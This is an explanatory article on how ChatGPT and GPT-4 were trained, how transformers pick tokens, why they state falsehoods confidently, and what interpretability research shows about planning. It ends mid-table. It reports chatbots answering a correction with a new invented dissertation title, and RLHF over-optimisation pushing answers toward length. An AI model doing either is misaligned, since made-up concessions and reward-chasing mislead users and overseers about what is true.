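# How GPT-4 and ChatGPT write fluent long text, why they state falsehoods with confidence, and why they admit mistakes

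## What GPT-4 and ChatGPT are, and how they were trained

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers users' questions and requests using a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. OpenAI added GPT-4, one of the models ChatGPT has used, in March 2023. The replies are usually long, grammatical and well organised, but some contain false statements written in the same tone as the true ones. When a user objects, the model often apologises and changes its answer, sometimes to another false one.

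An invented exchange shows these behaviours together. A user asks a chatbot for a short biography of a computer scientist who is respected in his field but not famous. The chatbot writes four tidy paragraphs on his university, research and prizes, and ends with the title of his doctoral dissertation. The user says the title is wrong. The chatbot apologises for the confusion and supplies a second title, which is also made up. This kind of failure is well documented. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced a paper co-written by Adam Tauman Kalai, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when researchers asked for the title of his dissertation. It also gave three wrong dates when they asked for his birthday.

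### The models and the product

People use the name "ChatGPT" for both a product and the model inside it. The product is a website and a set of apps, with features such as web search and a memory of past conversations. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces more text. At launch this was a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the product on launch day as "an early demo of what's possible" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

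OpenAI has since changed the model many times while keeping the product's name. Most of the dates below come from two running OpenAI logs, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* and *Model Release Notes*. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions.

| Date | Model | Place in the line |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 series | Launch of ChatGPT as a free research preview |
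| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | For paying subscribers only |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Faster successor to GPT-4 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | First of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest chat model up to then, without such a working |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Reasoning models that can search the web and run code as they work |
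| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | One system that switches between quick answers and reasoning |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Successive updates |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | At first for a limited set of organisations |
| 8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | For everyday chat |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | The newest models |

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 and shut off old versions of the model for developers on 23 October 2026 (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). For everyday chat, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers now get GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October release.

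Even one name can cover several versions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT about two weeks after launch so that it declined fewer questions, and announced improvements to its factuality twice in January 2023. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o at least six times between August 2024 and April 2025. The tools available to the model changed too. Until OpenAI added web browsing, ChatGPT could not look anything up and answered from what the model had learned in training. An error rate for "ChatGPT" therefore means little unless we know which model was tested, when, and whether web search was on.

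### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is often a single token, while a rare surname may take several. The model's context is all the text it uses to choose the next token, including what it has already written. To produce a reply, the model chooses a token, adds it to the context, and repeats this until it chooses a token that marks the end.

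A conversation works the same way. At each turn, the software gives the model the whole dialogue so far, including the model's own replies, as one text to continue. When a user objects to an answer, the input for the next reply therefore includes both the answer and the objection.

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Nobody labels the statements in that collection as true or false; as OpenAI puts it, the model "sees only positive examples of fluent language". Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may list five more questions, because many documents on the web are lists of questions.

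Post-training is everything done to turn the base model into one that replies to its user. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the same sequence of next-token prediction followed by training on human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the details of its data. The 2022 ChatGPT launch post, though short, is the better guide to how the base model became an assistant.

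### How OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's lines. OpenAI converted the data behind InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed single instructions, into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations. The learning task was still to predict the next token, but the text to predict was now a helpful assistant's reply.

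Next came the reward model, a second model whose job is to score answers. OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and had the model generate several alternatives to it. Trainers ranked the alternatives from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the reward model learns from such pairs. In the method that OpenAI had published for InstructGPT, and which it reused here, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores translate into a predicted preference:

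P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, it gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the trainers' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score an answer that no person has read.

The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The chatbot wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the chatbot in small steps to make answers with better-than-expected scores more probable. The InstructGPT method also subtracts a penalty from the score when the chatbot's word choices drift far from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Without a penalty like this, the chatbot can learn to produce odd texts that score well but that no person would like.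 OpenAI repeated the process several times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Nothing in this procedure measures truth directly. The trainers can favour accurate answers in their rankings only as far as they notice the accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that this stage had no "source of truth" and that trainers tended to prefer longer answers.

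To show what the new training had changed, OpenAI asked both InstructGPT and ChatGPT to tell about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus came in 2015 and was "very excited to be here". ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506 and could not have made the trip, then offered to pretend that he had, and wrote a long paragraph about how skyscrapers and smartphones would probably surprise him. Both answers are fluent, but only ChatGPT corrected the false premise. RLHF alone can't explain this difference, because both models were trained with it. ChatGPT was also trained on dialogue data and built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, but a single example chosen by OpenAI can't show which of these was responsible.

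OpenAI wrote in the opening lines of its launch post that the dialogue format "makes it possible for ChatGPT to answer followup questions ...", challenge false premises and turn down improper requests. So the company presented the admission of mistakes as a feature from the first day. In one sense the claim is almost trivially right, because a system that answers a single instruction and stops has no later turn in which to admit anything. But the post gives no figure for how often ChatGPT's admissions were correct, or how often it failed to admit a mistake.

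Another sample in the same post contains such a mistake. A user pastes in some code and asks why an error never shows up. ChatGPT suggests that a channel, which carries data between parts of the program, "is never closed", and recommends adding a line to close it. The pasted code already has that line as its second statement, but the sample ends before anyone points this out.

### The word "hallucination"

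Researchers and companies call such errors hallucinations. OpenAI defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", though the same article also describes a hallucination as an untrue answer that a model gives confidently. The first definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require judging how confident a text is. It covers the invented dissertation titles and the unclosed channel, which ChatGPT introduced as only a "potential issue". It excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and fiction that a user has asked for, since nobody is asserting it.

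Some writers object to "hallucination" because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model answering a question about a dissertation perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for what certain patients with memory damage do when they fill a gap with an invented recollection and believe it. That word suits the dissertation titles well because it places the fault in recall and rules out any intent to deceive, but it still treats the error as a breakdown in something that otherwise works by remembering. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, rejects both words. It takes its term from Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who cares and wants to hide it. The article argues that the model produces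 true and false sentences by the same process, which aims at plausible text, so a false sentence is not a malfunction. "Bullshit" is the most informative of the three words, but it also makes the strongest claim, because it implies that nothing inside the model tracks truth, which experiments can test. "Hallucination" has stuck mainly through habit, and it does little harm as long as it refers to the plausible false statement and not to a theory of how the statement came about.

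### What "admitting a mistake" can mean

The launch post's phrase about mistakes is also loose, and it covers at least three different events. One is concession, in which a user objects and the model agrees in its next reply that its earlier answer was wrong. The objection is already in the context, so the model has a reason to change its answer, whether or not that reason is good. The model can retract a true answer this way as easily as a false one.

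In a retraction, a model withdraws an answer that nobody has asked it to check. For example, it might give a date, continue for a sentence, and then write that the date cannot be right because the person had died by then. The model has no outside hint, so a retraction gives better evidence than a concession does that something in the model detected the error. Retractions are also harder to count, because a reasoning model can drop a wrong answer in its working, which a user who reads only the final reply doesn't see.

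Correction means replacing a wrong answer with a right one. It requires more than the other two, because a model may well detect that a dissertation title is false without being able to produce the true one. In the invented exchange about the computer scientist, the model conceded the error and gave a new title, but the new title was also false. If the first title had been true, the same apology would have been a mistake.

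## How predicting the next token produces fluent text

When the model invents a dissertation title, it still reads like a real one. The model writes it in the same way as a correct title. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The unfinished sentence "London is the biggest city in", from the physicist Masanori Hanada's lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), can illustrate each step.

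The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model" and discloses almost nothing else about its design. OpenAI has published such details for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the model builds on the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The sizes below are for gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4's may be quite different.

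### From text to vectors

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows GPT-4o's tokeniser splitting "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", with " is" becoming the number 382. A space is usually part of the same token as the start of the word after it. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "establish", "ment", "arian" and "ism". The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens, including pieces short enough to spell out any text. The London sentence has only common words, so we can assume it becomes six tokens, one per word.

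The token numbers are only labels, so the model looks up each one in a table and replaces it with a vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers. Training sets the values in this table, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. In Word2Vec, an early method for making word vectors, even adding and subtracting vectors gave meaningful results to some extent. Hanada gives the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "queen" and adding the vector for "man" gives a result close to the vector for "king".

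### Attention

At this point the vector for " city" is the same in a sentence about London as in one about Delhi. An operation called attention then brings in information from the surrounding text. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built a translation model around attention and named the design the transformer.

The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would help at this position, the key represents the kind of information the position has to offer, and the value is the information itself. To update the vector at " in", the model compares the query there with the key of each of the six tokens by taking a dot product: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A function called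 softmax turns these six results into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the average of the six values under those weights. For all positions at once, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Without the division by √d, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, which would make training difficult.

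Suppose the weights at " in" are 0.5 for "London", 0.3 for " city" and 0.2 in total for the other four tokens. Half of the output then comes from London's value, so the vector at " in" now carries information about which city the sentence is about. A text-generating transformer also applies a mask, which limits each position to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training.

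Each layer of gpt-oss-120b runs 64 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, with different query matrices. Hanada explains their use with the name "Franklin", which probably means Rosalind Franklin in a text about DNA and means Benjamin Franklin in a text about the $100 bill. Separate heads can track such different relations, though nobody specifies which relations each head tracks. Attention also needs a way to register word order, so gpt-oss-120b rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

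Older language models had no such access to earlier text. A trigram model counts three-word sequences and predicts each word from the two before it. Given only "city in", it could easily continue with "India". Recurrent networks came later. They read a text in order and kept a running summary of it, but Hanada notes that simple ones typically lost a word's influence within about ten steps. Attention can link the last token to the first in a single step, regardless of the distance between them.

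### Feed-forward layers and scores

After attention, each vector goes through a feed-forward network by itself. In the original transformer this network multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Without the step that sets negatives to zero, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and stacking layers would add little. gpt-oss-120b uses a smoother function for this step and splits the network into 128 "experts", four of which process each token. Together these networks contain about 98% of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

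The model adds the results of attention and of the feed-forward network to the existing vector, so earlier information survives. It repeats the two operations in 36 layers. Then it takes the final vector at " in" and multiplies it by one last matrix, which gives a score for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of token i is:

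pᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + …)

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that people often take this output to be the next word itself. A separate step picks a token from the list, and the model then runs again on the text with that token added.

### Choosing a token

The software can pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. It often does something in between. One way to adjust the randomness is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the probabilities of likely and unlikely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

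This example gives four candidates for the London sentence invented scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are e⁴ = 54.6, e³ = 20.1, e² = 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 83.1. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the candidate's probability. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 8, 6, 4 and 0 before the same calculation.

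| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " England" | 4 | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| " the" (as in "the UK") | 3 | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| " Europe" | 2 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| " India" | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% |

Nucleus sampling removes the unlikely candidates altogether. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales them to sum to 100%, and draws from that set. With p = 0.95 at temperature 1, " England" and " the" total only 89.9%, so the set also includes " Europe", which brings the total to 98.8%, and excludes " India". After rescaling, the three remaining tokens have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.5, the top two together exceed 95%, so " Europe" is excluded too.

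Even if each token has only a 1% chance of being bad, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad token. The bad token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

### What the model learns from the loss

All the matrices start out with random values. In pretraining, the model computes its probabilities at every position of a real text, and the training program checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the n tokens of the text:

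L = −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With the temperature 1 figures above, the loss at this position is 0.42 if the text continues with " England", 2.42 if it continues with " Europe", and 4.42 if it continues with " India". The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This raises the score of the token that actually occurred, most strongly where its probability was low, and lowers the scores of the others.

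The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Lowering the loss therefore means making real texts more probable. Lowering it by an average of 0.01 per token makes a 1,000-token text about 22,000 times as probable, so even a regularity that helps only occasionally is worth learning.

A model has to learn patterns that carry over from one text to another, because most sentences are new and memorising the training texts would not be enough to predict them. Hanada searched Google in December 2023 for "I was born in Yokohama and went to a high school in Tokyo" and found no exact match, although the sentence must be true of many people.

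Spelling is one of the easiest patterns to learn. After "ant", "idis" and "establish", the next token is almost certainly "ment", and any probability given to other tokens raises the loss. Grammar also helps with prediction, since "Many people are proud of" leads to "their" far more often than to "his". So does register, because a letter that opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" rarely goes on with "hey". Genres have their own order too. A recipe lists the ingredients before the method, and a scholar's biography usually mentions a university before any prizes. After the words "his dissertation, entitled" in a biography, a title full of technical nouns almost certainly follows.

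Some predictions require knowledge of the world. In Hanada's example, a football fan would expect "Messi is greater than" to be followed by Maradona or Ronaldo, but might expect Mbappé if the text has just discussed the 2022 World Cup final. GPT-2 learned to translate a little from translations in its training text, such as French phrases followed by their English meaning, without being trained specifically to translate. The loss is the same for all these patterns, and nobody has to list them in advance. But grammatical patterns appear in almost every sentence, while the title of one scientist's dissertation may appear once or never, so a model can learn what such a title looks like without learning the title itself.

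### Why always taking the likeliest token gives repetitive text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that greedy decoding gave some of the worst results, even though it picks the most probable token at each step. They had a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

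| Text | Passages ending in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Beam search extends several candidate texts at once to find one with a high overall probability. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, a beam search with 32 candidates repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from all tokens avoided the loops, but the text drifted off topic to "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attributed the drift to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get picked fairly often, and proposed nucleus sampling to exclude them.

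For most phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried, each repetition made the next one more probable, and greedy decoding has no randomness that could break the loop. The perplexity figures also show that people don't write the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious, and thought larger models alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

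Other researchers attributed the repetition to training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) that the loss itself leads models to give repeated and common words too much probability. They reduced the repetition by adding a penalty for unwanted tokens. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traced much of the problem to repetition in the training data.

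Today's ordinary chat models rarely get stuck like this, but loops have come back in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature. Larger models looped less, but as Holtzman and colleagues had expected, size alone did not solve the problem. In one family, the looping rate fell from 76% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 37% for one with 32 billion.

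One mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose for why models repeat themselves follows directly from the training loss. Suppose that at one point in a proof, the training texts take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. A weak model can't distinguish the correct step from four other possible ones, so it minimizes its loss by splitting the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it. This leaves the model in nearly the same situation, and it restates the fact again. A higher temperature breaks the loop but doesn't help the model identify the correct step. In the tests, small models at high temperatures still wrote longer answers than their larger teacher model.

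Bland writing can have a similar cause. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a chatbot's dull, middle-of-the-road style usually comes from choices such as a low temperature and further training towards generic phrasing, and that learning from the whole internet doesn't make it inevitable.

### Likelihood is not truth

The formula for the loss has no term for truth. Suppose a travel website in the training data contains the sentence "London is the biggest city in Europe", which is false because Istanbul and Moscow are larger. The loss at the last word is 2.42, and training raises the score of " Europe" to reduce it. The calculation would be the same if the sentence were true.

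Truth affects the model's predictions indirectly. Most people who write about London put it in the right country, so the true continuation is often the most likely one, and a model that predicts text well will get many facts right. But when the texts on a subject are few or mistaken, nothing in the loss trains the model to leave the answer out. In that case, Hanada writes, "the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking answer". Even perfectly accurate training text would not remove the problem, as a later section explains.

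Some of GPT-2's answers to factual questions, which Hanada reprints from OpenAI's 2019 paper on the model, show the result. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 answered California, with a probability of 59.2%, when the right answer is Alaska. It correctly named the Tiber as the river associated with Rome, but with a probability of only 48.6%. It also named Arnold Schwarzenegger as the actor who played John Connor in *The Terminator*, though he played another role in the film. Hanada observes that even the wrong answers are of the right kind, since GPT-2 named a state when asked for a state and an actor when asked for an actor.

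Sampling settings can't fix this. In the London example, lowering the temperature removed the false " Europe" only because its score was already low. When a false answer has the highest score, as California did, lowering the temperature makes it more likely to appear.

### Is it "just autocomplete"?

People sometimes dismiss chatbots as "just autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word. The phrase describes the loop correctly, and Lin accepts it, since the model predicts the next token and its pretraining rewarded nothing else. The phrase is also a useful reminder that fluent writing isn't necessarily accurate.

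Lin objects to the word "just" because it treats the training objective as a limit on what the finished system can do. He cites GeneGPT, a system that let OpenAI's Codex model send queries to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Codex was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries, and the results were added to its context. This shows what a good source of facts can add, but it is little evidence of how much the model knew on its own.

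Training also now goes beyond imitation. After pretraining gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems in coding, mathematics and science. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the related label "stochastic parrot", for a system that recombines words without understanding them, no longer fits models trained to reason. Experiments in the next section also show that a model can prepare for words further ahead, contrary to what the phone comparison suggests.

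*Language Models Model Language* (2025) offers a better version of the criticism, which is that these systems model language well but are imperfect tools because they "only" model language. This description fits a base model closely, but it fits less well once a system can search the web or has been trained on problems with checkable answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper from OpenAI, rejects the claim that models make errors because they write one token at a time. The argument for that claim is that a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" must continue with a date, whether or not it has any basis for one. The paper responds that, statistically, the autocomplete view matters no more than the fact that "any human speaker produces one word at a time".

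Kalai and his co-authors reply that false statements come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, in whatever order it produces the words. The probabilities of each next token determine the probability of a whole text, and the probabilities of whole texts likewise determine those of each next token. A model that produced an entire biography at once, but gave every possible biography the same probability as the token-by-token model does, would therefore state false birthdays exactly as often.

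They make this claim "from a purely statistical perspective, ignoring computation", and accept that a particular design can add its own errors. A person drafting a biography can leave the date blank, look it up, and fill it in later, but the basic loop never revises earlier tokens. Once the software has picked " Europe", the word stays in the context, and the model uses it in computing every later token.

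## How a long answer stays coherent

When the model writes the fourth paragraph of the invented biography, its context contains the user's question and the first three paragraphs. Much of the coherence of a long answer comes from attention, which lets the model use this earlier text each time it produces a word. The model also prepares for some words before it writes them, and post-training has taught it what a complete answer looks like.

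### Copying and tracking names

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the context. If token B followed token A earlier, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the scientist has the rare surname Waxwing, and the tokeniser splits it into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the first mention, a head in an early layer adds to the vector at "ax" the information that "w" came just before. When the model later writes "w" again, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "ax" and raises its score as the next token. The same process then produces "wing". It works even for a name that never appeared in the training data.

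Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of copying head, which attends to the end of a word and copies the meaning of the whole word. They disabled each kind separately in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token-copying heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens but left translation intact. Without the meaning-copying heads, it was worse at translating and listing synonyms but could still copy exactly. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. A model needs both abilities to write a long answer, because it has to repeat names exactly and return to the same ideas in different words.

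Telling the people in a text apart takes more steps. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to". One group of attention heads detects that "Tom" has appeared twice. A second group steers attention away from both mentions of Tom, and a third copies the remaining name, "Anna". When the researchers disabled the third group, backup heads copied the name instead.

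Copying alone would encourage the loops described in the previous section. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes other heads that counteract this by lowering a word's score when the model is about to repeat it from the context with high confidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4's heads, but the primer reports that induction heads appear broadly in transformer language models. None of these heads checks whether the text is true, so the model can repeat a wrong name throughout an answer as consistently as a right one.

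### Preparing for a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model also prepares for text it has yet to write. They gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model had considered possible rhymes before reaching the last word, the researchers examined its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer. They used a second network to break these down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

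When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its ending. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

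In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one network to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited text back into activations, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the change. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

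Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, then added that difference at a single token at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". To check whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance.

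In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model did prepare for a word one step ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it chose "an" because features for "accountant" were already active, and it chose "an" less often when the researchers switched such features off. The smallest models always chose "a". In couplets, steering could change the rhyme, but the middle words written under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original middle words did. Maar and colleagues may have found that the middle words had an effect because they removed the first line, so only the middle words could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which could have hidden a small contribution from the middle words.

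Some of what looks like planning may be the model referring back to earlier text. In the Qwen3 models, features that respond near the end of a line of verse direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model picks up the rhyme from there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar conclusion by copying activations from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another. In Gemma-3-27B, copying them at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect because these models take the rhyme from the word that set it. This was true even though a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could predict the coming rhyme at the line break.

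### How far ahead the evidence reaches

In these couplets the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, which is roughly the longest distance at which altering a plan has changed a specific later word in these experiments. Ordinary prose shows less evidence of such planning. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in continuations of general text, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency.

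The general subject of upcoming text can be read from a model's activations further ahead than the exact words. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a small Llama model's activations at the break between two paragraphs. The reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as a continuation by a model that had seen only that paragraph's first five tokens. With the better of two methods for recovering the subject, 76% of reconstructions were at least in a related field, compared with 4% of texts generated without context. But at most 15% of reconstructions by either method matched the real paragraph in moderate detail. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, there was little sign of the next paragraph's subject before the break.

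Researchers can also predict some properties of a whole answer from the model's activations before it writes the first token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations of four chat models as they finished reading a prompt. The probes predicted the length of the answer, the number of steps in a solution, which animal a story would feature, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. When asked directly, the models estimated the length of their answers poorly. *LARFT* (2026) likewise found that activations at the first generated token, mainly in the deeper layers, predict the final length.

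*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained a system on up to 500,000 prompts to forecast the average activation over an entire answer from the model's activations on the prompt. The forecasts were only slightly less accurate when the system used the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5, to forecast the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Since Qwen2.5 can't contain another model's plan, much of the forecast must rest on what any capable model can infer from the prompt, such as that a request for a recipe will lead to a list of ingredients.

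Hanna and Ameisen have a related objection to treating successful probes as evidence of planning. A program that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't plan, even though its future output is perfectly predictable. To count as planning, they require that an activation cause the later word and also shape the words leading up to it. By that standard, none of these studies has shown that a model plans a whole answer, though they don't rule it out in larger models.

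How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on grammar-like sequences prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network prepared further ahead. The text a model has already written can also partly replace a plan. For example, once a biography has covered a scientist's university and research, few natural topics remain. In an experiment on generating random samples, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that later tokens became more predictable from the activations as the model's earlier outputs built up in the context.

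### How post-training teaches the form and length of an answer

A base model is trained on answers of many shapes, from one-line forum replies to textbook chapters. Supervised fine-tuning narrows its output to the kind of answer the trainers wrote. If most of their examples open with a direct reply, make their points in order and close with a summary, the model learns that layout.

Training with the reward model then favours longer answers. In its 2022 launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT "often excessively verbose" and traced this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers "that look more comprehensive". Suppose a reward model scores a long answer 0.5 points higher than an equally accurate short one. By the formula in the first section, this means a predicted 62% chance that people will prefer the long one, and reinforcement learning will push the chatbot towards length. OpenAI also blamed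 over-optimisation, which means continuing to train a model to raise its score after the score stops matching what people like.

Training also affects where an answer stops, because the model learns from example answers when the end marker is likely. If the examples rarely run beyond a page or two, the model gets little training on longer answers, even when the context has room for a book.

The lengths of real outputs fit this account. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories, most of them meant to be 8,000 to 10,000 words long. GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words and never reached 3,000. LongWriter-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning to write very long texts, averaged 13,393. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to training on longer outputs.

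Li and colleagues also counted contradictions within each story. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Model | Average words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
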